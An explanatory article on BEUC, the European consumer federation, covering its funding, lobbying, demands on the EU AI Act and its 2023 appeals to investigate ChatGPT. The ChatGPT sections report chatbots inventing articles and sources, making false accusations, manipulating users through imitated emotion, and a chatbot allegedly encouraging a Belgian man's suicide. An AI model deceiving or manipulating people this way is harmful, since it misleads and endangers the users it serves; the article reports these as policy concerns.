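# BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, and its campaigns on AI regulation

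## What BEUC is and how it works on EU law

BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, is a Brussels-based federation of national consumer groups. Its initials come from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs. It represents its members before the institutions of the European Union (EU) and lobbies for consumer protection laws on subjects such as food labels, bank charges, medicines and energy bills. It took up artificial intelligence as the EU prepared the AI Act, its general law on the technology. BEUC has since campaigned on what the Act should require of companies, chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the later reopening of the rules.

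Consumer organisations from Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands created BEUC on 6 March 1962, according to *Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs (BEUC)*, its entry in the LobbyFacts database of lobbyists' declarations. BEUC's sixtieth-anniversary timeline (BEUC, 2022) shows that members ran their first joint test, a study of aspirin prices, in 1963, and that BEUC did not hire full-time staff and a director until 1978. The secretariat now has more than 50 people (BEUC, *Who we are*). It does not handle individual complaints, which consumers take to their national member, such as Which? in the United Kingdom or Forbrukerrådet in Norway.

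BEUC reported 46 member groups from 32 countries in April 2023, and its website listed 45 from 32 countries in December 2025. Testachats/Testaankoop in Belgium, Altroconsumo in Italy and OCU in Spain left on 1 January 2026. All three belong to another cross-border network, Euroconsumers. In a joint statement, BEUC and Euroconsumers (2025) attributed the split to "different strategies and organisational structures" but did not say what the differences were. BEUC reported "more than 40" groups from over 30 countries in February 2026, and 42 from 31 countries in August. Italy and Spain still have other groups in the federation, but Belgium, where BEUC has its office, has none.

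Monique Goyens and Ursula Pachl ran BEUC while the EU negotiated the AI Act, and Agustín Reyna has run it during the fight over reopening the law. Goyens was Director General for almost 17 years, until June 2024. Pachl joined as a legal officer in 1998 and was Deputy Director General from 2010 until the end of April 2024, when BEUC (2024) announced her departure. She oversaw its work on digital rights and enforcement and represented BEUC on the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI, according to a speaker's biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection. Reyna, a lawyer who had been at BEUC since 2010, succeeded Goyens on 15 June 2024, the date BEUC (2024) had set when it appointed him, and still held the post in July 2026.

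### Money and independence

BEUC had an income of €6.81 million in 2024. The largest part was an EU operating grant of €2.4 million (35.2%), according to BEUC's *Annual report 2024*. Private foundations paid €2.04 million for projects (29.9%), and members' fees brought in €1.88 million (27.6%). Projects won through EU calls for proposals added €303,363, bringing the EU's share of income to just under 40%. Two of the foundation projects relate to AI. The Adessium Foundation supports BEUC's work on how consumer law should change for digital markets, and Luminate funded training for consumer and digital rights groups that want to take companies to court.

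Full members pay BEUC 0.45% of their income and affiliate members pay 0.30%, according to its *Financial Information*. BEUC reimburses meeting costs for groups that contribute less than €2,000 a year, so richer members subsidise poorer ones. The departure of three groups in 2026 will reduce BEUC's fee income. The 2025 accounts, which predate the departures, show a surplus of €363,612, and RSM InterAudit's *Statutory Auditor's report* gave them an unqualified opinion.

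The EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their spending and staff, is a rougher guide. For 2019 BEUC declared lobbying costs of between €2.5 million and €2.75 million, and 33 people, equivalent to 24.75 full-time lobbyists. LobbyFacts flags both numbers as so high that BEUC may have over-declared them. Comparing a newer BEUC entry with a technology company's would be misleading because, according to Integrity Watch EU's *Lobbyists*, commercial bodies now report their lobbying budget while non-commercial ones report everything they spend.

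BEUC's papers carry a notice that the EU co-funds them and that the views are the author's own. BEUC gets two-fifths of its money from the institutions it lobbies, which raises the question of how independent it is. The European Commission, the EU's executive, defends the subsidy by arguing that good policy-making needs consumer federations. Of the four federations, only BEUC and ANEC, which works on technical standards, meet the Commission's funding criteria, according to its *European and international consumer organisations*.

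BEUC's *How we are funded* deals mostly with money from companies. BEUC refuses corporate money and vets every funder, and its Executive, which the members elect, must approve each new funder. One ground for automatic refusal is a funder's "direct connection with any of our activities". Read literally, that could rule out the Commission, which drafts the laws BEUC lobbies on, and BEUC does not explain why it doesn't.

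The argument about EU funding for campaign groups extends well beyond BEUC. The centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament initiated an inquiry into the financing of non-governmental organisations, and responded to its final report in November 2026 with a statement titled *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers' expense* (EPP Group, 2026). According to Mulder (2026) in *EU Friday*, the inquiry examined 119 funding contracts and found no wrongdoing and no proof that the Commission had required anyone to lobby Parliament. Mulder is a Brussels public-affairs consultant with little sympathy for the inquiry. Dirk Gotink, one of the report's two lead authors, had said in February that the issue was whether such funding was politically undesirable, not whether it was legal. Much of the argument concerned environmental groups, whose grants permit lobbying but do not require it (Euronews, 2025).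 BEUC's grant comes from a different programme, for consumer policy, but the same objection in principle applies to it.

BEUC's conduct gives fairly good evidence that its EU grant does not make it agree with the Commission. *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which bears the co-funding notice, urges lawmakers to reject several of the Commission's proposals. A subtler worry is that groups the EU chooses to fund get a louder voice than groups it doesn't. BEUC is also a contractor. Under an agreement with an EU agency, it runs the courses in its *Training Catalogue* (2026), which are intended for students including staff of the consumer authorities to which BEUC sends complaints.

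### BEUC's means of pressure

BEUC has no public powers. It works mostly by persuasion, and it must go to court to get an order that a company has to obey.

BEUC routinely responds to draft laws with position papers that set out, often article by article, what it wants kept, changed or deleted. Its February 2026 paper on the AI Act makes six recommendations of this kind. It also briefs governments that are about to chair the Council, the body in which national ministers vote on EU law, as with its *Memorandum for the Cyprus Presidency* (2025). Nobody has to adopt these papers or even reply to them, but access to officials helps. BEUC reported 178 meetings with the Commission in 2024, all but nine of them with staff below the rank of deputy director-general. It also counted more than 30 references to its work in the Commission's 2024 review of digital consumer law, which suggests that officials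 read its material, though they may have agreed with it already.

In a letter to an official, BEUC asks for something more specific, such as an investigation. It usually publishes these letters, as with those it sent to authorities about ChatGPT in April 2023. Joint letters carry some additional political weight because more organisations sign them. In October 2023, more than 100 civil society organisations signed one with BEUC about a loophole they saw in the draft AI Act. Letters have no legal force, however many organisations sign them, and the recipient may decline the request.

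BEUC and its members coordinate their actions because most enforcement in the EU is national. An authority in Oslo or Athens listens first to complainants from its own country, so several members act at the same time, each in its own country, while BEUC presses the EU institutions in Brussels. In February 2024 BEUC and eight members took this approach against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over its demand that users either pay or consent to the use of their data for advertising.

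An authority's duty to act on a formal complaint depends on the law behind it. A data protection authority must handle a complaint from a person whose data is at stake and tell them the outcome, though it decides how deeply to investigate. BEUC can also send an alert to the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) network, which links the national authorities that enforce EU consumer law across borders, but the law expressly allows those authorities to do nothing. After an alert about misleading environmental claims by airlines, the network announced an investigation in April 2024. BEUC sent another alert, on video games, that September. It also spent 13 years on the Google Shopping case, first as a complainant and then in court on the Commission's side, before the EU's top court confirmed in 2024 that Google had abused its dominance in search.

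BEUC and several of its members can also take companies to court. They are "qualified entities" under Directive 2020/1828, a status often held by consumer groups. A qualified entity can bring a representative action, which is one case on behalf of many consumers, to stop an unlawful practice or win compensation. Belgium has designated BEUC for cross-border actions, meaning those brought in a country other than the one that designated the group. The European Commission's *Cross-border Qualified Entities* lists BEUC among 78 such bodies. Unlike a paper or letter, a court ruling in the consumers' favour can bind the company. BEUC's *Collective Redress Two years on* (2024) describes a Belgian case in which about 55,000 subscribers might receive an average of €122 each.

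BEUC's *What is missing for collective redress to deliver for consumers?* (2025) lists serious obstacles: costs that can run into millions of euros, evidence held by the defendant, and long disputes over which country's courts should hear the case. The 2020 directive on collective redress also leaves open whether groups can claim collectively for non-financial harm, such as a loss of privacy, which could be much of the harm from AI products. BEUC wants all of this changed, so it has an interest in stressing the problems, but Bulgaria and Spain had indeed still not written the directive into national law in October 2025.

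### How a proposal becomes EU law

The Commission proposes a law. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council then each settle their own version. Small teams from Parliament and the Council meet with the Commission behind closed doors to negotiate a common text, in talks called trilogues. Parliament and the Council then both vote on that text. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive must be implemented through national law.

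BEUC lobbies differently at each stage. Before the proposal it talks mainly to the Commission. Afterwards it can supply amendments to members of Parliament while its member groups lobby their own governments. BEUC kept writing during the AI Act's trilogue, and published recommendations in October 2023, just before the third round of talks. Late bargains in trilogue decide the wording, but this stage is the hardest to follow from outside, which is one reason it is hard to show that any given phrase in the Act came from BEUC.

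### The AI Act in outline

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. These duties apply to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and to a lesser degree to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work.

The top tier of rules bans certain practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine, including harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in schools. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the Act, added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. That ban takes effect in December 2026.

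High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Some are safety components of products that other laws already regulate, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery. The rest fall in areas that the Act lists, including exam scoring, the sorting of job applications and credit scoring. Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and check that the system conforms before they sell it. However, Article 6(3) lets a provider avoid most of these duties if it concludes for itself that a system in a listed area poses no significant risk. BEUC calls this self-exemption, and it is the loophole that the joint letter of October 2023 referred to.

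The next tier down carries transparency duties. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers and deployers must mark or disclose certain synthetic content, such as deepfakes. The rest, which is most AI software, gets no substantial new duties from these tiers.

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall outside the tiers. They can do many tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess risks and report incidents. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether goods on sale meet safety law, supervise most other AI systems.

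### The laws that apply anyway

A company that sells an AI product must also obey older, more general laws. BEUC relies heavily on these laws because they protect people whether or not the AI Act classifies a product as high-risk.

| Law | What it covers | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer law, above all the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Misleading claims, aggressive selling, manipulative design | National consumer authorities and courts, with the CPC network for cross-border cases |
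| General Product Safety Regulation | Dangers from consumer products where no more specific safety law applies | National market surveillance authorities |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The collection and use of personal data, including for training AI | National data protection authorities, which coordinate through a European board |
| Digital Services Act | Illegal content and manipulative design on online platforms | The Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for the rest |

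The CPC network lets national authorities investigate a company together and press it for commitments, but it cannot fine anyone. If the company refuses, the authorities have to rely on their national powers. In October 2026, Euroconsumers called for an ambitious reform of the network's rules to end fragmentation and delays. The Consumer Safety Network has even less power. It is an expert group in which the Commission and national product-safety authorities exchange information, and only a national authority can order a product recall. Countries also divide enforcement work differently. In Bulgaria, a single commission enforces both consumer law and the product safety regulation, and is also the contact point for the CPC network.

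Shortly after he took office, Reyna told Armangau and Kroet (2024), in *Euronews Digital Summer*, that consumer law would apply to AI products. He said one of his main concerns was that lawmakers had written it before such products existed.

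## What BEUC asked for in the AI Act and what it got, 2020 to 2024

Well before the AI Act existed, BEUC was arguing that existing laws were not enough. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published its first plans for regulating AI, and BEUC replied the same day in *Europe's digital future must benefit consumers* (2020). It wanted binding EU rules that would let consumers understand and oppose automated decisions, make companies account for their use of AI, and give authorities the power to protect the public from harmful applications. It also accepted that duties should grow with the harm a system could do. The Commission took a similar view, so most of the later argument was about which systems counted as risky and what, if anything, the law should require of the rest.

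### The 2020 survey

In September 2020 BEUC published a survey suggesting that the public shared its worries. Consumer groups in nine countries had run it in November and December 2019. According to BEUC's survey report, *Artificial Intelligence*, a market research company put 22 questions online to about 11,500 people, with panels of just over 1,000 each in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 1,500 each in Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden. The survey also used a postal questionnaire in the first four countries.

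In Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 64% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that companies were using AI to manipulate consumers' decisions, compared with 52% in the other five countries. Respondents in those five could answer "no opinion", which the postal questionnaire in the first four didn't offer, so the difference in answer options may explain some of the gap.

A survey like this can show how many people believe that companies manipulate people with AI, which matters to politicians, but not whether the belief is true. Only 9% of respondents called themselves well informed about AI. They weren't hostile to it, since 91% thought it useful for predicting traffic accidents and 87% for predicting their health problems.

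Chivot attacked the survey in *Opaque Poll That Negatively Frames AI Will Scare Europeans and Harm Progress*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation. Two of Chivot's objections hold up well. Some 40% of respondents reported bad service from automated customer support, though only about 15% had used it. The survey also had no question about how often people got bad service from humans, so the 40% has no benchmark. Neither objection much weakens the manipulation figure, which only measures opinion.

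BEUC later cited that figure carelessly. A box in its 2021 position paper gives 64% and 52% as the shares of respondents who thought companies use AI to manipulate consumers *and* abuse personal data. These were separate statements in the survey, and fewer people (60% and 45%) agreed that AI would lead to more abuse of data.

### The 2021 position paper

The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained four bans, a list of high-risk uses and a few transparency duties. BEUC responded that October with *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021). Its main complaint was that the draft relied on voluntary codes for much of the AI that consumers encounter, such as connected toys, voice assistants and the software that picks what they see on social media. BEUC argued that people harmed by an AI system don't care which risk class it belonged to. It wanted every AI system to meet binding principles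 such as transparency, fairness, non-discrimination and safety, with heavier duties for riskier systems. The proposal was weak on how a company would know it had complied. BEUC wanted the data, method, intent and outcome of a decision all to be fair, but it offered no test of fairness.

The draft banned manipulative AI only if it worked subliminally and caused physical or psychological harm. BEUC wanted to remove the subliminal condition and add economic harm to the types of harm covered. Its examples included insurers that raise prices for customers who seem unlikely to switch, and AI that exploits a gambling addiction. It also objected to wording that seemed to require proof of intent, which EU law on unfair commercial practices does not require.

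BEUC asked for bans on social scoring by companies as well as public authorities, on companies' use of remote facial recognition in public places, and on emotion recognition outside narrow health and research uses. It argued against emotion recognition partly by citing psychologists who had concluded that a smile or a scowl is not a reliable sign of what a person feels.

The draft let providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. BEUC saw a conflict of interest, since providers also want to sell their products as soon as possible, and asked for outside assessment as the rule. It also distrusted technical standards, because providers that followed them would be legally presumed to comply, and industry dominates the private bodies that write them. BEUC did not want these bodies to decide which kinds of bias to prohibit.

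The draft gave consumers no rights of their own. BEUC asked for rights to an explanation, to object to an automated decision and have a human step in, to complain to an authority, and to claim compensation, including for non-financial harm. It also wanted consumer groups to be able to sue on behalf of many people at once. BEUC thought this was the only realistic way to get justice, because few individuals could challenge a company over a system whose workings they can't see.

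BEUC also objected to the draft Act's limits on national law. The first recital barred member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly allowed it. The draft defined AI systems very broadly but applied nearly all its duties to a narrow high-risk group. BEUC argued that this combination would stop a country from regulating AI toys, for example, more strictly, even though the Act imposed almost no duties on their makers. It wanted countries to be free to add limits in the public interest. The counterargument is that companies can't easily sell one product under 27 sets of rules. That is a good reason for common rules, but a weaker reason to stop countries from adding rules where the Act has almost none. General consumer and product safety law would still have applied to those systems.

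In November 2022 BEUC illustrated its demands with five cases in *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection*. Barbara pays more for car insurance because she lives in a poor neighbourhood. A rental platform turns Imanol away after software assesses his character. Felix is refused a credit card because of faulty data. Joana sees adverts for mood-improving medicines after software classifies her face as sad on video calls. A home assistant dares Lisa, who is four, to put her finger in an electrical socket. The cases don't show how often such things happen, but they are useful for testing what the law covers.

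### The 2023 negotiations and self-exemption

By the summer of 2023 Parliament and the Council each had their own version of the Act, and BEUC mostly preferred Parliament's. On 25 July BEUC published a paper for the negotiators, *AI and Generative AI* (2023). Mangin writes in *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations* that BEUC backed Parliament on the list of high-risk uses, on users' rights and redress, on assessing effects on fundamental rights, and on generative AI.

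ChatGPT had come out since the 2021 paper, and BEUC had already asked authorities to investigate it. BEUC now wanted specific rules for all generative AI, whatever its use. It wanted companies to publish their risk assessments, with a short version for consumers, and to release a system with a known risk only if they could mitigate that risk. In a letter of 2 October, BEUC warned that rules limited to high-risk uses would hardly apply to ChatGPT or the companion chatbot Replika, and that rules limited to big companies would not cover harmful products from small ones.

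Leaked drafts then suggested that negotiators were moving towards different duties for different kinds of generative AI. On 23 October 2023, BEUC called this approach weak and unclear in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI*. The same day, about fifteen start-up associations complained that the draft was unclear and that the duties would be too heavy for their members, as Mangin reported in *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

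BEUC opposed both Parliament's and the Council's changes to how a system becomes high-risk. Under the Commission's draft, every system meant for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. The Council wanted to exclude systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament wanted to include only those posing a significant risk; a provider that thought its system posed none would notify a national authority, which would have three months to respond. BEUC, the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, and 115 other organisations attacked both versions on 7 September in a joint statement, *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023). In its October letter, BEUC again asked legislators to close the loophole.

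Their main argument, in the full text that Access Now published, was that a company subject to the law should not decide whether the law applies to it. They warned that unscrupulous developers would exempt themselves, careful ones would bear costs that their rivals avoided, and authorities would lack the staff to check. BEUC's position had shifted a little. In 2021 it had proposed that providers assess the risk level of their own systems, but as an addition to the fixed list. That would have brought more systems under the rules, whereas the 2023 filter exempted some.

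The signatories blamed corporate lobbying for the filter. Businesses did support it. For example, Lewiatan's *EU AI Act* (2023), a set of recommendations from the Polish employers' confederation, endorsed Parliament's wording. But Parliament had already written that wording, so the endorsement doesn't show whether lobbying led to the filter.

The filter survived as the self-exemption in Article 6(3). Besides posing no significant risk, an exempt system must do one of four limited jobs, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*:

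- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment.

The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system, but does not need anyone's approval. An authority can later ask for the documents and overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to escape the rules.

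A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, so software that ranks job applicants could not use the exemption, though software that translates their applications for a recruiter might. DOT Europe (2023), which represents large internet companies, had objected that the profiling rule would make too many systems high-risk. The rule removes much of the danger that BEUC feared in credit scoring and recruitment. But the final text dropped the three-month check in Parliament's version, so a wrong exemption may go unnoticed until someone complains.

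### The demands and the final law

The table compares BEUC's main demands with the text of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which Parliament and the Council adopted that year. "Obtained" means that the law contains what BEUC wanted, whether or not BEUC was the reason.

| BEUC's demand | The 2024 Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binding principles for all AI systems | Article 95 encourages voluntary codes | Refused |
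| Bans on manipulation that causes economic harm | Article 5(1)(a) and (b) ban manipulation and exploitation that cause "significant harm", including to financial interests | Partly obtained |
| Ban on social scoring by companies | Article 5(1)(c) covers companies, but only if they treat people badly out of context or disproportionately | Partly obtained |
| Ban on most emotion recognition | Article 5(1)(f) bans it at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions; Annex III makes other uses high-risk | Partly obtained |
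| High-risk status for insurance pricing | Annex III covers life and health insurance | Partly obtained |
| Automatic high-risk status for all listed uses | Article 6(3) allows self-exemption, except for profiling | Partly obtained |
| Outside assessment of high-risk systems | Article 43 lets providers assess themselves in every listed area except some biometric systems | Refused |
| Right to complain | Article 85 lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority | Obtained |
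| Right to an explanation | Article 86 grants it for significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | Partly obtained |
| Rights to object and to compensation | None in the Act | Refused |
| Collective redress | Article 110 adds the Act to the directive on representative actions | Obtained |
| Specific rules for all generative AI | Articles 53 and 55 put duties on general-purpose models, with the heaviest on the most capable | Partly obtained |
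| Freedom for stricter national rules | Recital 1 keeps the bar | Refused |

BEUC had the most success on procedure and the least where it wanted to extend duties to all AI or take the assessment of products away from the companies that make them. Its two clear successes also have limits. An authority must take a complaint into account, but the Act doesn't oblige it to open an investigation, and the final text left out Parliament's proposed right to take an inactive authority to court. Article 110 lets consumer groups sue over breaches of the Act, but the Act itself provides no compensation, so that depends on another EU law or on national law.

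The recital on national rules in the adopted text (Council of the EU, 2024) is almost unchanged from the 2021 proposal. Article 2 lets countries keep or adopt laws on employers' use of AI that protect workers better, but the Act has no equivalent clause for consumers.

Many of these provisions have not yet taken effect. After the AI Omnibus, the high-risk rules for the areas in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

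### One case under both texts

In a hypothetical case, Imanol, who is French, wants to rent a flat in Rome for a weekend. The platform's software examines his social media activity, predicts that he will hold a party and gives him a low score, so he can't book a suitable flat that he can afford. The scenario was plausible. BEUC had noted in 2021 that Airbnb had patented software for judging customers' trustworthiness from online data, though it did not claim that the company was using it.

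The 2021 draft would have given Imanol almost no protection. Its ban on social scoring covered only public authorities and those acting for them. Holiday rentals were not on the high-risk list, so the platform would have had no duty to test the software for bias or keep a human in charge. He would have had to rely on older laws, mainly those on data protection.

The final Act probably bans what the platform did. Article 5(1)(c) now applies to companies. The software evaluates Imanol on his social behaviour and predicted personality, and the score leads to worse treatment. The article also requires that this treatment either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate. Posts for friends have little to do with renting a flat, and refusing someone because of a guess about a party looks hard to justify. The platform could argue that it did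 not evaluate him "over a certain period of time", which the article requires, but his posts may well span years.

The result could be the opposite if the platform had scored Imanol on complaints from its own previous hosts, because the data would then come from the same context and a refusal might be proportionate. BEUC wanted a ban in that case too.

Imanol could complain to an authority, and the platform would risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A consumer group could also go to court to stop the practice. But he would have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because holiday rentals are still not on the high-risk list. He would also need to use another law to claim compensation.

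### Opposite verdicts

Negotiators reached a deal on the Act late on 8 December 2023. The next day, in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023), BEUC called the result "underwhelming". It welcomed the right to complain, collective redress and the ban on social scoring. It regretted that emotion recognition remained legal, that the models behind systems like ChatGPT would not need an independent audit, and that AI toys and virtual assistants were "basically unregulated".

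That last phrase is a slight overstatement, since the bans apply to every AI system and a virtual assistant must disclose that it is a machine. Annex III lists only life and health insurance as high-risk, not insurance in general as BEUC said, so the Act would still not help Barbara with her car insurance.

Business groups made the opposite complaint. DOT Europe (2023) said the deal departed significantly from the original idea of regulating according to risk. Its statement is dated 7 December, before the talks had ended, so it can hardly be based on a close reading of the outcome. BusinessEurope (2023), the main European employers' federation, called the deal a positive step but said negotiators had rushed it. It also feared that legal uncertainty would discourage investment.

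BEUC objected mostly to what the AI Act left out, and BusinessEurope mostly to how unclear it was. Both could be right, so criticism from both sides doesn't show that the law struck a fair balance.

### Who pays when AI causes harm

The AI Act contains little on compensation, partly because the Commission had planned to address it in a separate law. In September 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken a duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. In its position paper of May 2023, BEUC objected that consumers would still have to prove fault, which is very hard when a system's workings are hidden. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw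 the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, did become law. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Consumers have to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not fault. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the product didn't meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm, so breaches of the AI Act's safety requirements can help consumers claim compensation.

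The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. If Lisa hurts herself at the socket, her parents can use the directive to claim against the maker of the home assistant. Barbara, Imanol and Felix can't, because they lost only money or the chance to buy something.

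## The 2023 call to investigate ChatGPT and what followed

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the AI Act was still a draft. BEUC did not want consumers to wait for the Act, and between March and June 2023 it publicly appealed to authorities three times to use existing laws.

### Three appeals in three months

On 30 March 2023 the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a US campaign group, complained about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. *OpenAI's ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint* (Meyer, 2023) reports that CAIDP wanted the FTC to stop further commercial releases of OpenAI's GPT models until the company had safeguards against deception and bias. CAIDP also wanted independent assessments before and after each launch.

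BEUC made its first appeal the same day in *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), which called on EU and national authorities to investigate ChatGPT and similar chatbots immediately, but not to halt them. BEUC offered no evidence of its own at this stage and relied on CAIDP's complaint for the risks.

In April BEUC sent two letters, one to the Consumer Safety Network on the 12th and another to the CPC network and the Commission. Foo reported in *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others* that BEUC asked the CPC network to investigate the risks urgently, find out where chatbots were already in use in consumer markets, and consider remedies. BEUC feared that plausible but false answers would mislead people, especially children. It asked the safety network to share information and start its own investigation.

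BEUC's members made the third appeal on 20 June, when they alerted their national authorities. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) puts the number of countries involved at 14, but its footnote lists 14 groups from 13 countries, because two were Greek. The fourteenth country may be France, where UFC-Que Choisir supported the action by publishing a warning to consumers. Agence Europe's *Consumer associations in 13 EU countries call on their authorities* placed all 13 countries in the EU, but three of them, Iceland, Norway and North Macedonia, are not members.

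### Why BEUC wanted action under older laws

BEUC argued that the AI Act would come too late and might not cover chatbots. It was right about the delay, since the first bans did not apply until February 2025. The worry about coverage was reasonable too, because a chatbot that can discuss anything has no single use that could be put on a list of high-risk uses. BEUC said in June that existing laws, by contrast, "apply to all products and services, be they AI-powered or not".

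That is true in principle, but of those laws, data protection law fits chatbots best. A company needs a legal basis for training a model on personal data and must tell people what it does with their data. A data protection authority can open a case without a complaint, order a company to stop, and fine it.

The law on unfair commercial practices applies less clearly because it covers conduct connected with selling or supplying a product. A company could break it by exaggerating its chatbot's accuracy, or if the chatbot misdescribes goods the company sells. It is less clear that a wrong answer about history would break the law.

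Product safety law was the most uncertain route. In 2023 the general rules still came from a 2001 directive written mainly for physical goods, which the current regulation replaced in December 2024. SAICC, which campaigns on companion chatbots, tried this route in a complaint about Chai Research, a company that makes them. The group argued that Commission guidelines from 2004 required manufacturers to assess a product's risks before selling it, and doubted that Chai had done so.

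Neither the authorities nor the two networks had to act on BEUC's appeals. A data protection authority must handle a personal complaint, but a press release or letter from a federation doesn't count as one. The June alerts went to national authorities, which can give companies orders, but the alerts were only requests.

### The incidents in the safety letter

BEUC's letter to the Consumer Safety Network relied heavily on incidents reported in the press. The gravest was the suicide of a Belgian man after conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on Chai's app. This was a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot caused his death, because a single case can't show what he would have done without it.

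BEUC has not always kept to that distinction. Its *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), produced with a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po, states in a footnote that the chatbot "convinced him to sacrifice himself". The headline of the news story it cites uses the milder word "encouraged", in quotation marks. But the report mostly presents the claims in later US lawsuits over suicides as allegations.

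The letter also mentioned Replika and cases in which chatbots had invented articles and made false accusations against people. Such inventions are much easier to prove, because anyone can check whether a newspaper published an article. They show that the fault was real, but not how often it happened or how many people it misled.

### *Ghost in the machine*

The June action coincided with a much fuller account of the risks, the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Ghost in the machine* (2023). The Council (Forbrukerrådet) wrote it between February and May 2023. It mainly reviews known problems and existing law. BEUC contributed to it, so it wasn't independent support for BEUC's position. Other contributors came from the German consumer federation vzbv, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Access Now and the University of Bergen.

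BEUC's press release sorted the harms into six groups:

- **Power and accountability:** some developers have closed their systems to outside scrutiny, so nobody else can tell how they collect data or reach decisions.
- **Wrong output:** a chatbot can give bad medical advice or make up its sources.
- **Manipulation:** a chatbot that imitates human emotion can make users feel guilty or push them into paying for something.
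- **Bias:** image generators sexualise women, particularly women of colour, much more often than men.
- **Privacy:** companies may train image generators on photographs without the knowledge of the people in them.
- **Security:** fraudsters can produce convincing text in bulk.

The Norwegian report's summary lists three more: the automation of human tasks, environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. BEUC may have left these out because consumer authorities have less power over them. Some of the six were problems people had already observed, such as the sexualised images, while others were largely predictions, such as the use of chatbots for mass fraud.

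The report is useful on whom to hold responsible. One company may assemble the training data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth offer it to the public. OpenAI ran its image generator DALL-E itself and could change it at any time, whereas Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion and so could not control what people did with their copies. A rule aimed only at the original developer, or only at the company dealing with consumers, would therefore miss some harms.

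The Norwegian Consumer Council recommended strong obligations for developers and deployers. It also wanted authorities to enforce existing law immediately, and governments to give them enough resources to do it, while legislators worked on new rules.

### Italy's order, fine and defeat in court

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, the day of BEUC's first appeal, but not because of it. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the authority had opened the case on its own initiative after press reports of a technical fault on 20 March. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations.

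The Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. After the company offered concrete changes, the Garante agreed in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) to reconsider the ban, and ChatGPT returned to Italy at the end of April. Within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, a way for people to opt out of having their data used for training, and age checks, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). These are the clearest changes any European authority obtained from OpenAI in 2023.

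The Garante continued its investigation and in December 2024 announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported the main findings, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people. The Garante also found that OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had no system for checking users' ages, and had not run an information campaign it had ordered. It told the company to run a six-month campaign in the Italian media.

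The Tribunale di Roma (2026), which heard OpenAI's appeal, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company with a main base in an EU country deals mostly with that country's data protection authority. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. On 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main base, and the court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to the Irish authority.

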